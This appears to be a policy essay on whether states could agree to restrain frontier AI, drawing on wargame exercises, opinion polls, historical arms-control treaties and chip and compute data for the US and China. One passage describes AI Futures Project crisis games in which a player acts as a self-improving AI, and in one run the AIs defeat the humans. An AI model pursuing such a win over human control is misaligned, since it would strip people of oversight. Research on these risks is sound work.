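In tabletop exercises, participants play roles in an unfolding story and can negotiate, bluff and misjudge one another. In Intelligence Rising, they play states such as the United States and China and developers such as Alphabet, Microsoft and Baidu. *Strategic insights from simulation gaming of AI race dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2025) draws on the experience of people who facilitated 43 of these games over four years. International agreements emerged repeatedly, as did challenges to their robustness. Cybersecurity was very important, and unexpected crises could change the course of a game. Because the evidence comes from facilitators' observations, it is better for showing how agreements come under strain than for estimating how often they would last.

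RAND has run a larger programme of 52 two-hour sessions based on nine scenarios, with policymakers, researchers, technologists and industry leaders taking part, according to its researcher Rich Girven. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes six runs of one scenario, "Two Moonshots". Participants, acting as advisers to the US President, first learn that China has decided to spend $200 billion on reaching artificial general intelligence (AGI) within 12 months. A leading American company then announces that it has crossed a threshold that it says amounts to AGI, and asks the government for support.

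The advisers divided according to which danger they took more seriously. Those who worried more about falling behind China than about threats to humanity wanted to hold back China's progress or speed up America's. Those who stressed safety were willing to give up some of the American lead in return for an understanding with Beijing. As the formal models would predict, participants who expected a lasting advantage for whoever got there first also favoured a more aggressive response, even one that bypassed normal government procedures.

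The set-up steers the discussion, however. It opens with a Chinese crash programme, and because everyone advises the same president, nobody can find out what China would accept. Another RAND scenario starts from a shared disaster instead. *Infinite Potential* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026) describes ten exercises in which 119 officials, analysts and other experts dealt with a pandemic caused by the accidental release of a virus designed with AI. Participants who are first presented with AI as a source of pandemics may be readier to cooperate than those who are first presented with it as a Chinese crash programme.

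The AI Futures Project, whose researchers forecast the path to superintelligence, runs exercises in which one participant plays the AI. In *A crisis simulation changed how I think about AI risk*, Adler describes playing that role. Each 30-minute round represented a few months, during which the AI became more capable, including at training its successors. Adler notes that the exercise is limited because a human player cannot think of the plans a real superintelligence would.

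One participant in these exercises played two versions with opposite results. In the first, the US government was unusually competent and alarmed about AI and led an international agreement to pause for as long as possible, and the humans won easily. In the second, China was the competent and alarmed party while the other human players behaved roughly as one would expect today, and the AIs won easily. China had less computing power and influence than the United States and little to offer an American government that would not bargain. It could not win over even economic partners such as Brazil. The game began about nine months before superintelligence, so China had little time to try anything else. One of the organisers thought China could have played more aggressively.

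The contrast between the two games suggests that it matters who proposes an agreement. A leading state can offer to give up an advantage, whereas a state that is behind has to ask its rival to do so. But two games prove little, and a designer who makes one government wise has already decided much of the outcome. *Plan A*, the AI Futures Project's proposal for an international deal, drew partly on tabletop exercises. The same group wrote the plan and built the games, so a successful pause in one of them is weak evidence that the plan would work.

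### How much restraint the public wants

Governments find it easier to sign an agreement that their citizens support. Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, surveyed 14,239 people in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, the United Kingdom and the United States in December 2025. People in all seven countries agreed that AI requires regulation, and agreement was strongest in China, the United Kingdom and the United States.

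The survey also included a conjoint experiment, in which people chose between pairs of invented proposals. The proposals varied in whether they put safety or innovation first, whether governments or technology companies were in charge, and whether the rules were national or international. Putting safety first made people 12 percentage points more likely to choose a proposal. People also preferred government to company control and international to national rules, but these preferences were only about a quarter as strong.

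Public demand for international rules was weakest in the United States and China, the two countries that a treaty would restrict most, which the averages don't show. People in Brazil, Germany, India, South Africa and the United Kingdom preferred international rules, but Americans had no clear preference and Chinese respondents preferred national ones. The Chinese preference for safety over innovation was also too small to be statistically significant.

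Someone can want both strict safety rules and rapid progress, so none of this measures support for slowing down. In a March 2026 Ipsos poll listed by the advocacy group Public Citizen (2026), 66% of Americans agreed that AI development needs to slow down. Roussel and colleagues cite an earlier American survey in which about 60% supported the Future of Life Institute's call for a six-month pause.

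Support for a ban depends heavily on the alternative. AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) reports a June 2026 survey that asked 1,007 likely US voters to choose between pairs of policies. One option, a ban on systems more powerful than today's until research proves them safe, beat no regulation by 63% to 17% but lost to mandatory safety standards by 66% to 21%. Most people who chose the ban over no regulation were probably rejecting the absence of rules more than asking for a halt.

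In the same survey, 82% of voters agreed that companies should not build AI smarter than humans until they can demonstrate control over it. Taken literally, this is close to supporting a temporary ban, which only 21% preferred to safety standards. Both supporters and opponents of a halt could therefore cite the survey. The 82% is higher partly because respondents only had to agree or disagree with a single statement, which mentioned no drawbacks or competing policies, and people tend to agree with statements that sound reasonable.

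Questions about a treaty are rarer, and the answers can be hard to interpret. The AI Policy Institute found 55% in favour of international coordination and 26% against, but the question was about common standards with allies, so the result is little guide to views on a deal with China. *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds* (2025) is more relevant because it asked Americans whether they would support "a global ban on data centers" large enough to train AI smarter than humans. However, it averaged the answers with those to two other questions, one of them about a global ban on developing sentient robots and AIs. A high average could therefore reflect unease about sentient machines as well as support for limits on computing power.

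### When the question mentions China

In most polls that mention that China might overtake the United States, voters still favor regulating AI, although opponents of regulation often argue that understanding this risk would change their minds. *Voters say go slow on AI development* (Balara, 2025) reports that in a December 2025 Fox News poll, 8 in 10 voters preferred careful development to manage risks, and 2 in 10 preferred rapid progress to stay ahead of countries like China. The choice was somewhat lopsided because the wording left out the possibility that America might lose its lead by being careful.

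*Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* (Swartz, 2026) describes an April 2026 Change Research poll of 2,702 registered voters. A majority wanted stricter AI rules even if these potentially ceded the lead to China, and more Republicans favoured regulation than opposed it. The company's survey a year earlier also found majorities for stricter rules, for keeping America's lead and for slowing China's development. Swartz concludes that voters want both safety and the lead over China, but choose safety when they have to pick one. However, the 2026 question presented losing the lead only as a possibility, and voters might answer differently if they thought it was certain.

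Hearing about China persuades some people to support faster AI development. In an older poll by America's New Majority Project, the share of Americans who wanted policies that would develop AI as quickly as possible rose 14 points after they considered the threat of China becoming the world leader, but only to 33%.

Distrust may be the larger obstacle to a treaty. In the same poll, 74% of Americans did not trust the Chinese Communist Party to comply with an agreement limiting AI development, and only 4% trusted it a great deal. A president who signed a treaty would need to show the public how the United States could detect cheating, whatever the intelligence agencies privately believed.

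Pew Research Center's *What Americans think about the global AI race* (2026) found that 43% of 3,488 adults surveyed in June 2026 thought it extremely or very important that the United States lead the world in developing AI. Another 34% called it somewhat important, and 22% said it was not too or not at all important. The share who called it extremely or very important was 54% among Republicans and 34% among Democrats. By age, it was 56% among people 65 and over and 26% among those under 30.

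Pew also found that 36% of Americans believe China is ahead in developing AI, while 12% believe the United States is. Most of those who named a leader were therefore wrong, at least about frontier models, where the United States leads. Believing that China is ahead could reduce support for an agreement if people want to catch up first, or increase it if they want a deal that would hold China back. Pew did not ask about slowing down, so its results don't show which reaction is more common.

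### Military AI and countries with little data

*Beyond Killer Robots* (2026) surveyed 9,000 people in nine countries, including China, Germany and the United States, about six military uses of AI that differed in lethality and human control. People who saw AI as beneficial were much more supportive of these uses. Contrary to the researchers' expectations, people who saw greater risks in AI were also more supportive. Some of them may want their own armed forces to have AI because they fear what an enemy would do with it.

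Lundgren and Tallberg found that support for international over national rules was stronger for AI in warfare than for AI in policing or the workplace. The two findings can both be true, because someone may want an army to have AI and also want every army to follow the same rules. The public could therefore support a treaty on how armed forces use AI but oppose one that leaves them without it.

Most evidence on public support for explicit limits on frontier AI comes from the United States. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, considers such support plausible there and in the United Kingdom but notes that data are sparse in most countries. The lack of data matters most for China. Chinese respondents in the seven-country survey answered questions about regulation in general, not about a pause or a treaty with the United States, and some may have hesitated to disagree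 with their government. British respondents had one of the strongest preferences for safety and also favoured international rules, but their answers do not show how many would accept a halt.

### What AI researchers think

A treaty could be more credible if AI researchers agreed on the danger. In late 2023, Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 people who had published at leading AI conferences. Between 38% and 51%, depending on how the question was worded, saw at least a 10% chance that advanced AI would lead to outcomes as bad as human extinction. Most also thought research on reducing AI's risks should get higher priority. But they disagreed about whether faster or slower progress would be better for humanity.

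Researchers can therefore take the danger seriously without supporting a slowdown. Some may think that safety research will keep up, or that the benefits are worth the risk. The survey also predates three years of rapid progress, including AI models that now do a growing share of the leading companies' research, so opinion may have changed a lot since. Employees of frontier companies called for international coordination in July 2026, but this doesn't show how common their view is, because people who sign a statement are not a random sample of their colleagues. For negotiators, the most useful new survey would ask researchers in both the United States and China which specific limits they would accept, and what evidence would persuade them to lift those limits.

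## What earlier treaties restrained and what they failed to restrain

States have occasionally agreed to give up useful weapons and profitable products. In *Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control*, Scharre and Lamberth (2022) reviewed attempts at arms control from ancient bans on poison to modern treaties. They attribute the results to how much states want restraint and how workable it is. States want restraint less the more useful a weapon is to them, and more if the weapon seems especially cruel or destabilising. Restraint is workable if the rules are clear, states can see whether others comply, and few countries have to agree.

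### The Baruch Plan

In 1946 the United States was the only country with atomic bombs. It had a strong military incentive to keep its lead, and the Soviet Union had an equally strong incentive to catch up. Advisers to the US State Department, led by the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer, thought inspections alone would not be enough. They proposed that a United Nations authority control all the raw material for bombs and run every atomic activity with a military use. The authority would spread its plants among many countries, so that no state would gain a decisive advantage if the agreement broke down. The United States would hand over its bombs in stages.

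*International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021) describes how the financier Bernard Baruch changed this plan before presenting it to the UN. He wanted swift punishment for violators, possibly by atomic attack, and no Security Council veto on atomic matters. He also wanted to begin with a survey of Soviet resources, which would have revealed Moscow's secrets while Washington had given up little and could still back out. The Soviet delegate Andrei Gromyko proposed instead that all atomic bombs be destroyed within three months of a treaty taking effect, and that each country set the penalties for violations in its own laws. Each plan required the other side to take the first big risk. In December 1946 ten members of the UN's atomic energy commission voted for Baruch's plan, and the Soviet Union and Poland abstained, which amounted to a veto.

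Zaidi and Dafoe call the failure "overdetermined", meaning it had more than enough causes. The two governments had conflicting interests around the world, and by the middle of 1946 both were negotiating largely for propaganda. The original plan also relied on supplying countries with "denatured" nuclear fuel that nobody could use in a bomb, but such fuel is not possible.

Overconfidence may have made a deal seem less urgent. Two senior American science officials warned in 1944 that other countries could catch up within four years, but the first Soviet test in August 1949 still surprised most US planners. Together, the American and Soviet arsenals grew from fewer than 20 bombs in 1947 to more than 10,000 by 1959.

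Hatz (2025) reports in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* that RAND researchers concluded Moscow rejected the plan because it saw an attempt to cement American dominance. Chinese state media have already made the same objection to Amodei's proposal to slow AI development while tightening controls on chips for China. But the episode is also somewhat encouraging, because influential people in a country with a monopoly on the world's most powerful weapon seriously considered giving it up. Zaidi and Dafoe attribute this to the shock of the bomb, the terrible war that had just ended and a well-organised campaign by scientists. The opportunity for an agreement lasted about a year.

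### Limits between rivals: battleships and missiles

The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 limited the battleships and aircraft carriers of the United States, Britain, Japan, France and Italy. Each wanted a stronger fleet, but all wanted to avoid an expensive building race. The treaty allowed the United States and Britain 525,000 tons of battleships each, Japan 315,000, and France and Italy 175,000 each. It did not provide for inspectors. Each navy could rely on its own intelligence because battleships take years to build, and their heavy guns and armour make them easy to tell from merchant ships.

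The treaty slowed the race in battleships, although several parties violated its terms or its spirit. Navies also competed in cruisers, which the treaty limited in size but not in number. Japan resented its smaller share and gave notice in 1934, and the treaty lapsed at the end of 1936. Finke considers the treaty relevant to AI because it set numerical limits on ships that nobody had yet built, much as a compute threshold would limit future models. Just as navies competed in cruisers, companies will put more effort into better training methods if an agreement limits only training compute.

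When the United States and the Soviet Union signed the Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty (START) in 1991, they had spent decades building far more nuclear weapons than either needed to deter the other. Extra warheads add little to the security of a state that can already retaliate after any attack, so both could cut their arsenals with little loss of security. START allowed each side 6,000 long-range warheads. Its successor New START, in force from 2011, allowed 1,550, though the two treaties counted warheads differently.

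START needed the agreement of only two governments, and they could check on each other closely. *Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024) describes satellite monitoring, data exchanges and short-notice inspections. At some sites, foreign inspectors could stay around the clock and search every vehicle large enough to hold a banned item.

Verification under New START broke down over the war in Ukraine, which had nothing to do with the treaty's terms. Inspections paused during the COVID-19 pandemic, and Russia did not let them resume. In February 2023 it suspended its participation in the treaty, citing Western support for Ukraine. Russia and the United States both said they would keep to the numerical limits, but neither could verify the other's compliance as well as before. The treaty expired in February 2026.

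Threats from countries outside a treaty can also end it. In 2002 the United States left its 1972 treaty with the Soviet Union that limited missile defences, because it wanted protection against terrorists and "rogue states". An AI agreement between the United States and China could face the same problem if a third country began to catch up.

### Stopping the spread of nuclear weapons

The Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT) of 1968 asked much less of the strongest states than the Baruch Plan had. The five recognised nuclear powers kept their weapons and promised to negotiate disarmament. Other members gave up the right to build them, accepted inspections by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) and received help with civilian nuclear power. The RAND researchers whom Hatz cites argue that the treaty became possible only when the superpowers could destroy each other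 and both gained from keeping other countries from getting nuclear weapons. They see no comparable understanding on AI yet.

In 1963 President Kennedy feared that there might be 15 to 25 nuclear powers by the 1970s. There are nine today. Of these, India, Pakistan and Israel never joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, and North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003. The treaty is probably only part of the reason the number stayed low, because allies such as West Germany and Japan also had US protection and so had less need for their own bombs.

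Iran shows how much the nuclear inspection system depends on outside help. An Iranian opposition group exposed the country's secret nuclear work in 2002, and IAEA inspectors then found that Iran had broken its obligations. The agency cannot punish anyone, so it reported Iran to the UN Security Council, which imposed sanctions. In 2015 Iran accepted limits and extensive monitoring in return for sanctions relief. The United States withdrew from that deal in 2018, while the IAEA was still reporting that Iran was complying. Iran reduced its compliance as American sanctions tightened. Israel and the United States bombed Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025. Inspectors were able to do their work for much of this time, but they could not make either Iran or the United States abide by the deal.

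### A ban without inspectors

The Biological Weapons Convention took effect in 1975 and bans the development, production and stockpiling of biological weapons. The United States gave up little by joining, because President Nixon had already ended the American offensive programme in 1969. The Soviet Union signed but secretly expanded its programme. Its Biopreparat organisation operated from 1973 to 1991, employed more than 50,000 people, produced large quantities of anthrax and smallpox, and prepared some of these agents for delivery by intercontinental missiles. Western governments learned how large the programme was only after two of its scientists defected, Vladimir Pasechnik in 1989 and Ken Alibek in 1992.

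The convention has no formal way to check compliance. Members have filed yearly reports on their laboratories since 1987, and the office that supports the treaty had three full-time staff. In 2001 the United States rejected a proposed inspection system. Its negotiator argued that a cheater could still hide significant work in legitimate facilities it did not have to declare, and American officials also worried about trade secrets. Governments can be reluctant to accept weak inspections, which impose some of the burdens of strong ones but give little assurance of compliance.

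Wasil and colleagues conclude that verification is essential. Scharre and Lamberth take a less strict view, noting that several agreements have worked without formal inspections because states could observe each other by other means and feared retaliation. Germany murdered people with poison gas on a vast scale during the Second World War, but it never used gas against powers that could retaliate with it. Neither observation nor fear of retaliation restrained the Soviet biological programme, because other states could not see it and so could not respond.

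### Restraint on companies

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, is closer to the AI case because private companies make many of the chemicals it covers. Chemical weapons have some military value because, for example, they force enemy troops to fight in gas masks, which make it harder to see, breathe and shoot. But they rarely decide wars, and most armies could give them up. The commercial stakes were mainly trade secrets and exports. Companies must declare their work with listed chemicals and admit inspectors, and member states may not trade some of these chemicals with countries outside the treaty. The American chemical industry helped shape the inspection rules and then urged the US Senate to approve the treaty, because its companies would have lost sales if the United States had stayed out.

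The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) carries out the inspections. A member that suspects cheating can also demand a "challenge inspection" with as little as 12 hours' notice. The accused state cannot refuse, and only a three-quarters vote of the OPCW's executive council can stop the inspection. No member used this unusually strong power in the treaty's first 25 years, perhaps because an accusation would damage diplomatic relations.

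By 2023 the members of the Chemical Weapons Convention had destroyed all the stockpiles they had declared. But Syria kept using chemical weapons after joining in 2013. Russia protected it in the Security Council, and the OPCW could do little more than suspend some of Syria's membership rights.

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 faced a stronger commercial incentive. It restricted chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), cheap chemicals used in refrigerators, aerosols and foam, because they destroy the ozone layer that shields life from ultraviolet light. American producers had long opposed limits, and DuPont, the largest maker, cut back its search for substitutes in the early 1980s. In 1986 DuPont and the industry's main lobby group began to support international limits. They expected stricter American rules in any case and preferred a treaty that would bind foreign competitors too. A treaty would also create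 a market for substitutes, which cost more than CFCs and would otherwise sell poorly. In 1988 DuPont promised to stop making CFCs.

The Montreal Protocol took effect only once countries representing two-thirds of world consumption had joined, which kept a large group of outsiders from undercutting the early members. It also barred members from importing CFCs from non-members, and later from exporting to them, so a country that stayed out risked losing suppliers and customers. Poorer countries received ten extra years to comply and, from 1990, a fund to pay for the change. China joined in 1991 and India in 1992. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) attributes the protocol's success to scientific consensus, available alternatives and such financial help.

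Cheating still occurred, but scientists could detect it by measuring the air. Measurements published in 2018 showed that emissions of one banned CFC had been rising for several years. Researchers traced much of the increase to eastern China, and emissions then fell.

The Paris Agreement on climate change has had more trouble. Fossil fuels are much harder to replace than CFCs, and the agreement imposes no trade penalty on countries that stay out. Finke notes that only 57 of 194 parties had submitted their new climate plans by September 2025, seven months after they were due. The United States has withdrawn twice.

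Like DuPont in 1986, companies that now want international limits on AI would like their competitors to face the same rules. But DuPont had another product to sell. A company that stops training stronger models can improve the products it builds on existing ones, though this is a poor substitute if customers and investors pay mainly for better models. Pacing would be easier for companies to accept than a halt because they could still expect to sell better models later.

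Scientists have also restrained themselves without a treaty. In 1974 a group led by the biochemist Paul Berg asked colleagues to postpone certain experiments that combined DNA from different organisms. At the Asilomar meeting in February 1975, scientists replaced this pause with rules requiring more secure laboratories for riskier work. The US National Institutes of Health made the rules a condition of its grants in 1976 and later relaxed them as the danger proved smaller than many had feared.

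The researchers gave up little, since the pause lasted only months and applied to everyone they competed with for publications. The biotechnology industry barely existed yet. Biopreparat was already operating, and the agreement at Asilomar did not stop it. An earlier attempt at restraint went less well. Before the Second World War, the physicist Leó Szilárd tried to persuade other physicists to keep their work on nuclear fission secret. Hatz cites a study by Katja Grace, which found that he had limited or ambiguous success.

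### What the successes share

The next table compares the cases on three conditions that might explain their results. The answers are rough judgements.

| Case | Was it cheap to comply? | Could others see cheating? | Was it costly to stay out? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baruch Plan | No | Only with intrusive controls | No | Never adopted |
| Washington Naval Treaty | Yes, it saved money | Yes | Yes, it risked an arms race | Lapsed after about 14 years |
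| Non-Proliferation Treaty | For most members | Often | For most states | Nine nuclear powers |
| START and New START | Yes | Yes | Yes, the rival could build more | Large cuts, then expiry |
| Biological Weapons Convention | For the United States | No | No | Huge secret violation |
| Chemical Weapons Convention | For most members | Usually | Yes, in lost trade | Declared stockpiles destroyed, but Syria cheated |
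| Montreal Protocol | Once substitutes existed | Yes, with a delay | Yes, in lost trade | CFCs almost eliminated |
| Paris Agreement | No | Yes | No | Many late plans, two US withdrawals |
| Asilomar | Yes | Partly | Yes, in lost grants | Held, then relaxed |

Most of the agreements that worked required little sacrifice, which in the terms of the race models means that a state or company gained little by speeding up alone. The Biological Weapons Convention shows that this is not enough if one party values the weapon more than the others do and can hide it. New START met all three conditions and still expired, because its members' wider relationship had collapsed.

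Scharre and Lamberth find that a treaty's legal status has little or no bearing on whether states keep it. States have broken legally binding treaties, especially in war, and kept informal arrangements such as the Australia Group, whose members restrict exports that could help others make chemical or biological weapons. But most of these cases concern what governments do themselves, whereas an AI agreement would also have to bind companies.

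Decision rules can also weaken an agreement. The Wassenaar Arrangement coordinates controls on exports of weapons and of goods with both civilian and military uses, and its members decide everything by consensus. Wasil and colleagues report that Russia has used the consensus rule to block updates to the control lists, so other members have had to add new controls on their own. If a global AI agreement required unanimity to change a compute threshold, one member could keep the threshold fixed while training methods improved.

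It may also take a disaster to get governments to negotiate. *Architecture Without an Architect?* (2026) points out that the IAEA followed Hiroshima and Nagasaki, and that the modern taboo on chemical weapons owes much to trench warfare in the First World War. It cites the Montreal Protocol as an example of faster action. Even after a disaster, governments may achieve little for a long time. The Baruch Plan failed 16 months after Hiroshima, and the NPT came 23 years after the bombing.

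### How well the comparison fits AI

*The Tragedy of Productivity* (2025) compares AI with nuclear, chemical and biological weapons on eight dimensions and concludes that AI is the hardest to control on all of them. It describes AI as extremely valuable to both armies and economies, impossible to separate into civilian and military kinds, impossible to observe because it is software, and cheap to start developing. The argument is more convincing for AI in general than for frontier training. Anyone can copy a model whose weights are public, but few companies can afford the chips and electricity to train a new frontier model, and large data centres are hard to hide.

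Katzke and Futerman make a similar distinction, drawing on research suggesting that arms control works best when outsiders can tell military from civilian uses of a technology and when the technology is not spread throughout a country's armed forces and economy. If it is that widespread, inspectors may learn far more than they need to.

In 1964 American and Soviet negotiators failed to agree on a freeze on ballistic missiles, partly because both countries also launched spacecraft with these rockets and from the same sites, and because Moscow refused the inspections Washington wanted. By the early 1970s, military missiles stood in underground silos that looked nothing like civilian launch pads, and the two governments agreed on limits they could check by satellite. But talks on banning anti-satellite weapons failed repeatedly between 1978 and 1989, because a spacecraft that can repair a satellite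 can also disable one, and inspections could have exposed other military secrets.

Katzke and Futerman accept that, by this standard, arms control for AI in general is unlikely to succeed. They think limits on developing superintelligence are more promising, because states could keep the data centres used for training apart from those that run military AI. This separation would protect military secrets better than commercial ones. Inspectors at a training site might still learn how a company builds its models, and those methods are among its most valuable assets.

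Chips are the closest AI equivalent to the uranium and plutonium that nuclear inspectors track. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) argues that limits are practical to verify because AI chips are expensive and specialised, and frontier development needs thousands of them. In 2022, Scharre and Lamberth also saw chips as a possible point of control, but warned that more efficient methods could reduce the number needed and that China and the United States were both building up their own chip industries. Hatz's review notes that AI also differs from nuclear material because chips are not radioactive, which makes them harder to detect, and because a thief can copy a model's weights once it has been trained.

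A more basic problem, according to Zaidi and Dafoe, is that the value of nuclear weapons levels off once a state can retaliate after any attack, but there is no obvious point at which more capable AI stops being useful. START limited weapons that both sides already had in excess. An AI agreement would require states to give up gains they have not yet had and may overestimate. In 2021 Zaidi and Dafoe also listed differences that favour an AI agreement, such as great-power relations that were less hostile than those between the United States and the Soviet Union in the 1940s. Rivalry between the United States and China has made that advantage less certain.

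AI also changes faster than most technologies covered by past treaties. Countries protected the ozone layer in stages. They agreed to cooperate on research in 1985, to halve their use of CFCs in 1987, and later to end it. Finke argues that AI moves too quickly for a first stage without binding limits, so countries would have to agree on restrictions first and on the conditions for relaxing them later.

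Precise definitions in a weapons ban are risky when the technology changes fast. In 1899 governments banned shells designed to spread poison gas, but not gas released from canisters, and Germany used this gap in the First World War. Scharre and Lamberth therefore recommend that bans on new weapons focus on what the weapon is meant to do, not on technical details. The successful ban on lasers designed to permanently blind people works this way. They think states could agree to limit particular military uses of AI, but that banning all of them would be as impractical as banning industrialisation would have been in the late 19th century.

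This advice is harder to apply to frontier AI, where the concern is often a general ability that can't be defined by a single purpose. A compute threshold is a technical detail that will become outdated, but inspectors can measure it. A ban on superintelligence has a clear purpose, but governments might disagree about whether a particular model was dangerously close.

Experts could help settle such questions. Maas (2019), in *How viable is international arms control for military artificial intelligence?*, draws on the history of nuclear weapons to argue that organised communities of experts can advance arms control and that established norms can slow the spread of weapons. He also warns that many military uses of AI will remain prone to "normal accidents", failures that arise in complex systems even when people are supposed to be in control. Expert influence also has limits. When scientists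 campaigned for international control of atomic energy in 1946, politicians adopted their plan but then changed the parts that mattered most to Moscow.

### Few cases, chosen with hindsight

There are few past treaties to learn from. In *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, Baker (2023) counts more than a dozen nuclear agreements with verification requirements. Outside the nuclear field, he finds only two major arms control agreements since the Second World War with such requirements: the Chemical Weapons Convention and a treaty on conventional forces in Europe that its members have since abandoned. Even the nuclear agreements are not independent tests, because many involved the same two governments and built on one another.

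Researchers also choose which cases to study. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) presents two treaties that survived, the NPT and the Chemical Weapons Convention, as the strongest precedents for binding AI rules. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) concentrates on nuclear weapons partly because AI researchers already know concepts like deterrence. That familiarity makes the argument easier to follow but doesn't make nuclear weapons the best comparison. Such studies rarely include proposals that governments dropped before negotiating a text, so they may make agreement look easier than it is.

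It is also hard to know what a treaty changed. Many successful bans cover weapons that armies did not much want, and some armies might have given them up anyway. Zaidi and Dafoe warn that the early attempt to control atomic energy is in some respects a single observation, and that one large shock could have changed the outcome. They suggest learning more from how the people involved formed beliefs and made decisions than from the final result. Hatz adds that a poor analogy can still be useful, since working out why a nuclear policy would fail for AI helps identify what an AI agreement would need to do differently.

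## Who would have to take part, and what might bring them in

START needed only two governments, while the Montreal Protocol needed many more. The number needed for an AI agreement depends on how many countries could build frontier models if others stopped, and that depends mainly on their access to chips.

### Who has the computing power

Most of the world's AI chips are in the United States. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI trends, estimates in *Geopolitics of AI* that 72% of the AI computing power added since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10% to China, including chips that China makes itself. Its *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) puts the world total at the equivalent of around 20 million Nvidia H100 chips.

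All other countries together have only 18% of the 20 million H100-equivalents, but that is still 3.6 million. Barnett (2026) estimates in *The Closing Window* that training a frontier model may take 10,000 to 100,000 chips. The rest of the world therefore has enough for dozens of such projects, if anyone could bring the chips together.

Ownership of AI computing power is about as concentrated as its location. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle held 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Google has about a quarter of the computing power sold since 2022, mostly in chips of its own design. OpenAI and Anthropic depend almost entirely on these large cloud companies for computing power. The figures are approximate, because Epoch AI's data miss some owners and its unit, the H100-equivalent, compares chips only by peak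 speed.

China's computing power is harder to count because Chinese companies also use smuggled chips and rent capacity abroad. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* describes two independent estimates, one based on adding up the chips China had bought, smuggled, made or rented, and the other on the computing power needed to train and run China's models. Both come to roughly 2.8 million H100-equivalents, about 14% of Epoch AI's world total, but ChinaTalk considers the figure reliable only to within an order of magnitude.

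Epoch AI estimates that smuggled chips made up about a third of China's total through 2025. Renting chips abroad is legal, and iG's *Como empresas de IA da China contornam sanções para obter chips* (2026) cites an IFP estimate that data centres abroad would provide about 24% of China's computing power by the end of 2026, three-quarters of it in Southeast Asia. The estimates use different dates and totals, but together they suggest that roughly half of China's computing power depends on chips that Washington did not mean China to have or could try to cut off.

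### Where the chips come from

No country can make the best AI chips alone. The table lists the main steps.

| Step | Main companies | Where they are based |
|---|---|---|
| Designing the chips | Nvidia, Google, AMD, Amazon, Huawei | United States, China |
| Making the most advanced lithography machines, which print circuits on silicon | ASML | Netherlands |
| Supplying light-sensitive coatings and other materials | Several Japanese companies | Japan |
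| Making the chips | TSMC | Taiwan |
| Making high-bandwidth memory, which feeds data to the chips | SK Hynix, Samsung, Micron | South Korea, United States |
| Joining chips and memory in one package | TSMC | Taiwan |

The research institute Stanford HAI (2026) reports that TSMC makes almost every leading AI chip and that Nvidia's designs account for over 60% of the world's AI computing power. ASML is the only company that makes the extreme-ultraviolet machines needed for the most advanced chips. A competitor could not quickly replace these companies. Barnett notes that new chip manufacturing processes have historically taken decades to mature.

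China is trying to build its own supply chain, but Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will produce less than 4% as much AI computing power as Nvidia in 2026. Memory is a large part of the problem. By 2028, Epoch AI expects Nvidia to have 11 times as much usable high-bandwidth memory as Huawei and to get nine times as much computing power from each gigabyte. Multiplying the two gives Nvidia about 99 times as much computing power. If Huawei added smuggled memory equal to ten times its domestic supply, its output would still be only about 11% of Nvidia's.

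China has other strengths, including a power grid that generates about twice as much electricity as America's and many talented researchers. In *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, Qian argues that these matter less than they seem. Electricity can't replace missing chips, and of 100 Chinese-origin AI researchers who worked at American institutions in 2019, 87 were still at American institutions in 2025.

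### How far apart the two countries are

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google make the strongest American models. China's developers include large technology companies such as Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance, and start-ups such as DeepSeek, Zhipu and Moonshot. *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab* (Gul, 2026) contrasts America's three frontier companies with a changing group of dozens in China. But the six leading Chinese companies together earn only about a tenth as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic do.

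Researchers usually measure the gap between the countries in months. They test the best Chinese model, find an earlier American model that did about as well, and count the time between the two releases. Epoch AI combines many tests into a single score. DeepSeek-V3.2 scored 144.6 in December 2025, close to the 144.9 of OpenAI's o4-mini, released that April, which put DeepSeek about seven and a half months behind. But its true score could plausibly have been anywhere from 141.0 to 147.2. The top of that range almost matches an American model from July, and the bottom is just short of one from February.

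Since 2023, Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months, with a range of four to 14. CAISI (2026), the US government's centre for testing AI, found DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind in April. According to The Washington Post, British government researchers put the lag in hacking ability at four to seven months for a Chinese model released in June, down from six to ten the year before. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, reports that the overall gap could grow to nine months as the United States restricts China's access to chips and American companies try to stop *distillation*, the training of a model on the outputs of a stronger one.

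Some reports describe the countries as nearly level. China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) gives a difference of around 3%, and Caixin Global (2026) cites 2.7% from Stanford's annual AI Index. These figures are compatible with a gap of several months, because they compare scores on a given day and a small difference can take a long time to close. On Epoch AI's scale, for example, OpenAI's best score rose by less than 2% between August and December 2025.

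Comparing release dates can also understate the American lead. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* adds about two months to the usual estimate because OpenAI and Anthropic often use their best models internally for months before releasing them, while Chinese companies tend to release theirs quickly.

For an agreement, it matters more how much of China's progress depends on America's. IFP estimates that leading American developers have about 16 times as much computing power as Chinese ones. Based on past trends, that should put them about 13 months ahead, but the actual lead is about half that. IFP attributes the difference to distillation. According to ChinaTalk, Chinese developers gain somewhat more from other benefits of following behind, such as cheaper training data and proven methods.

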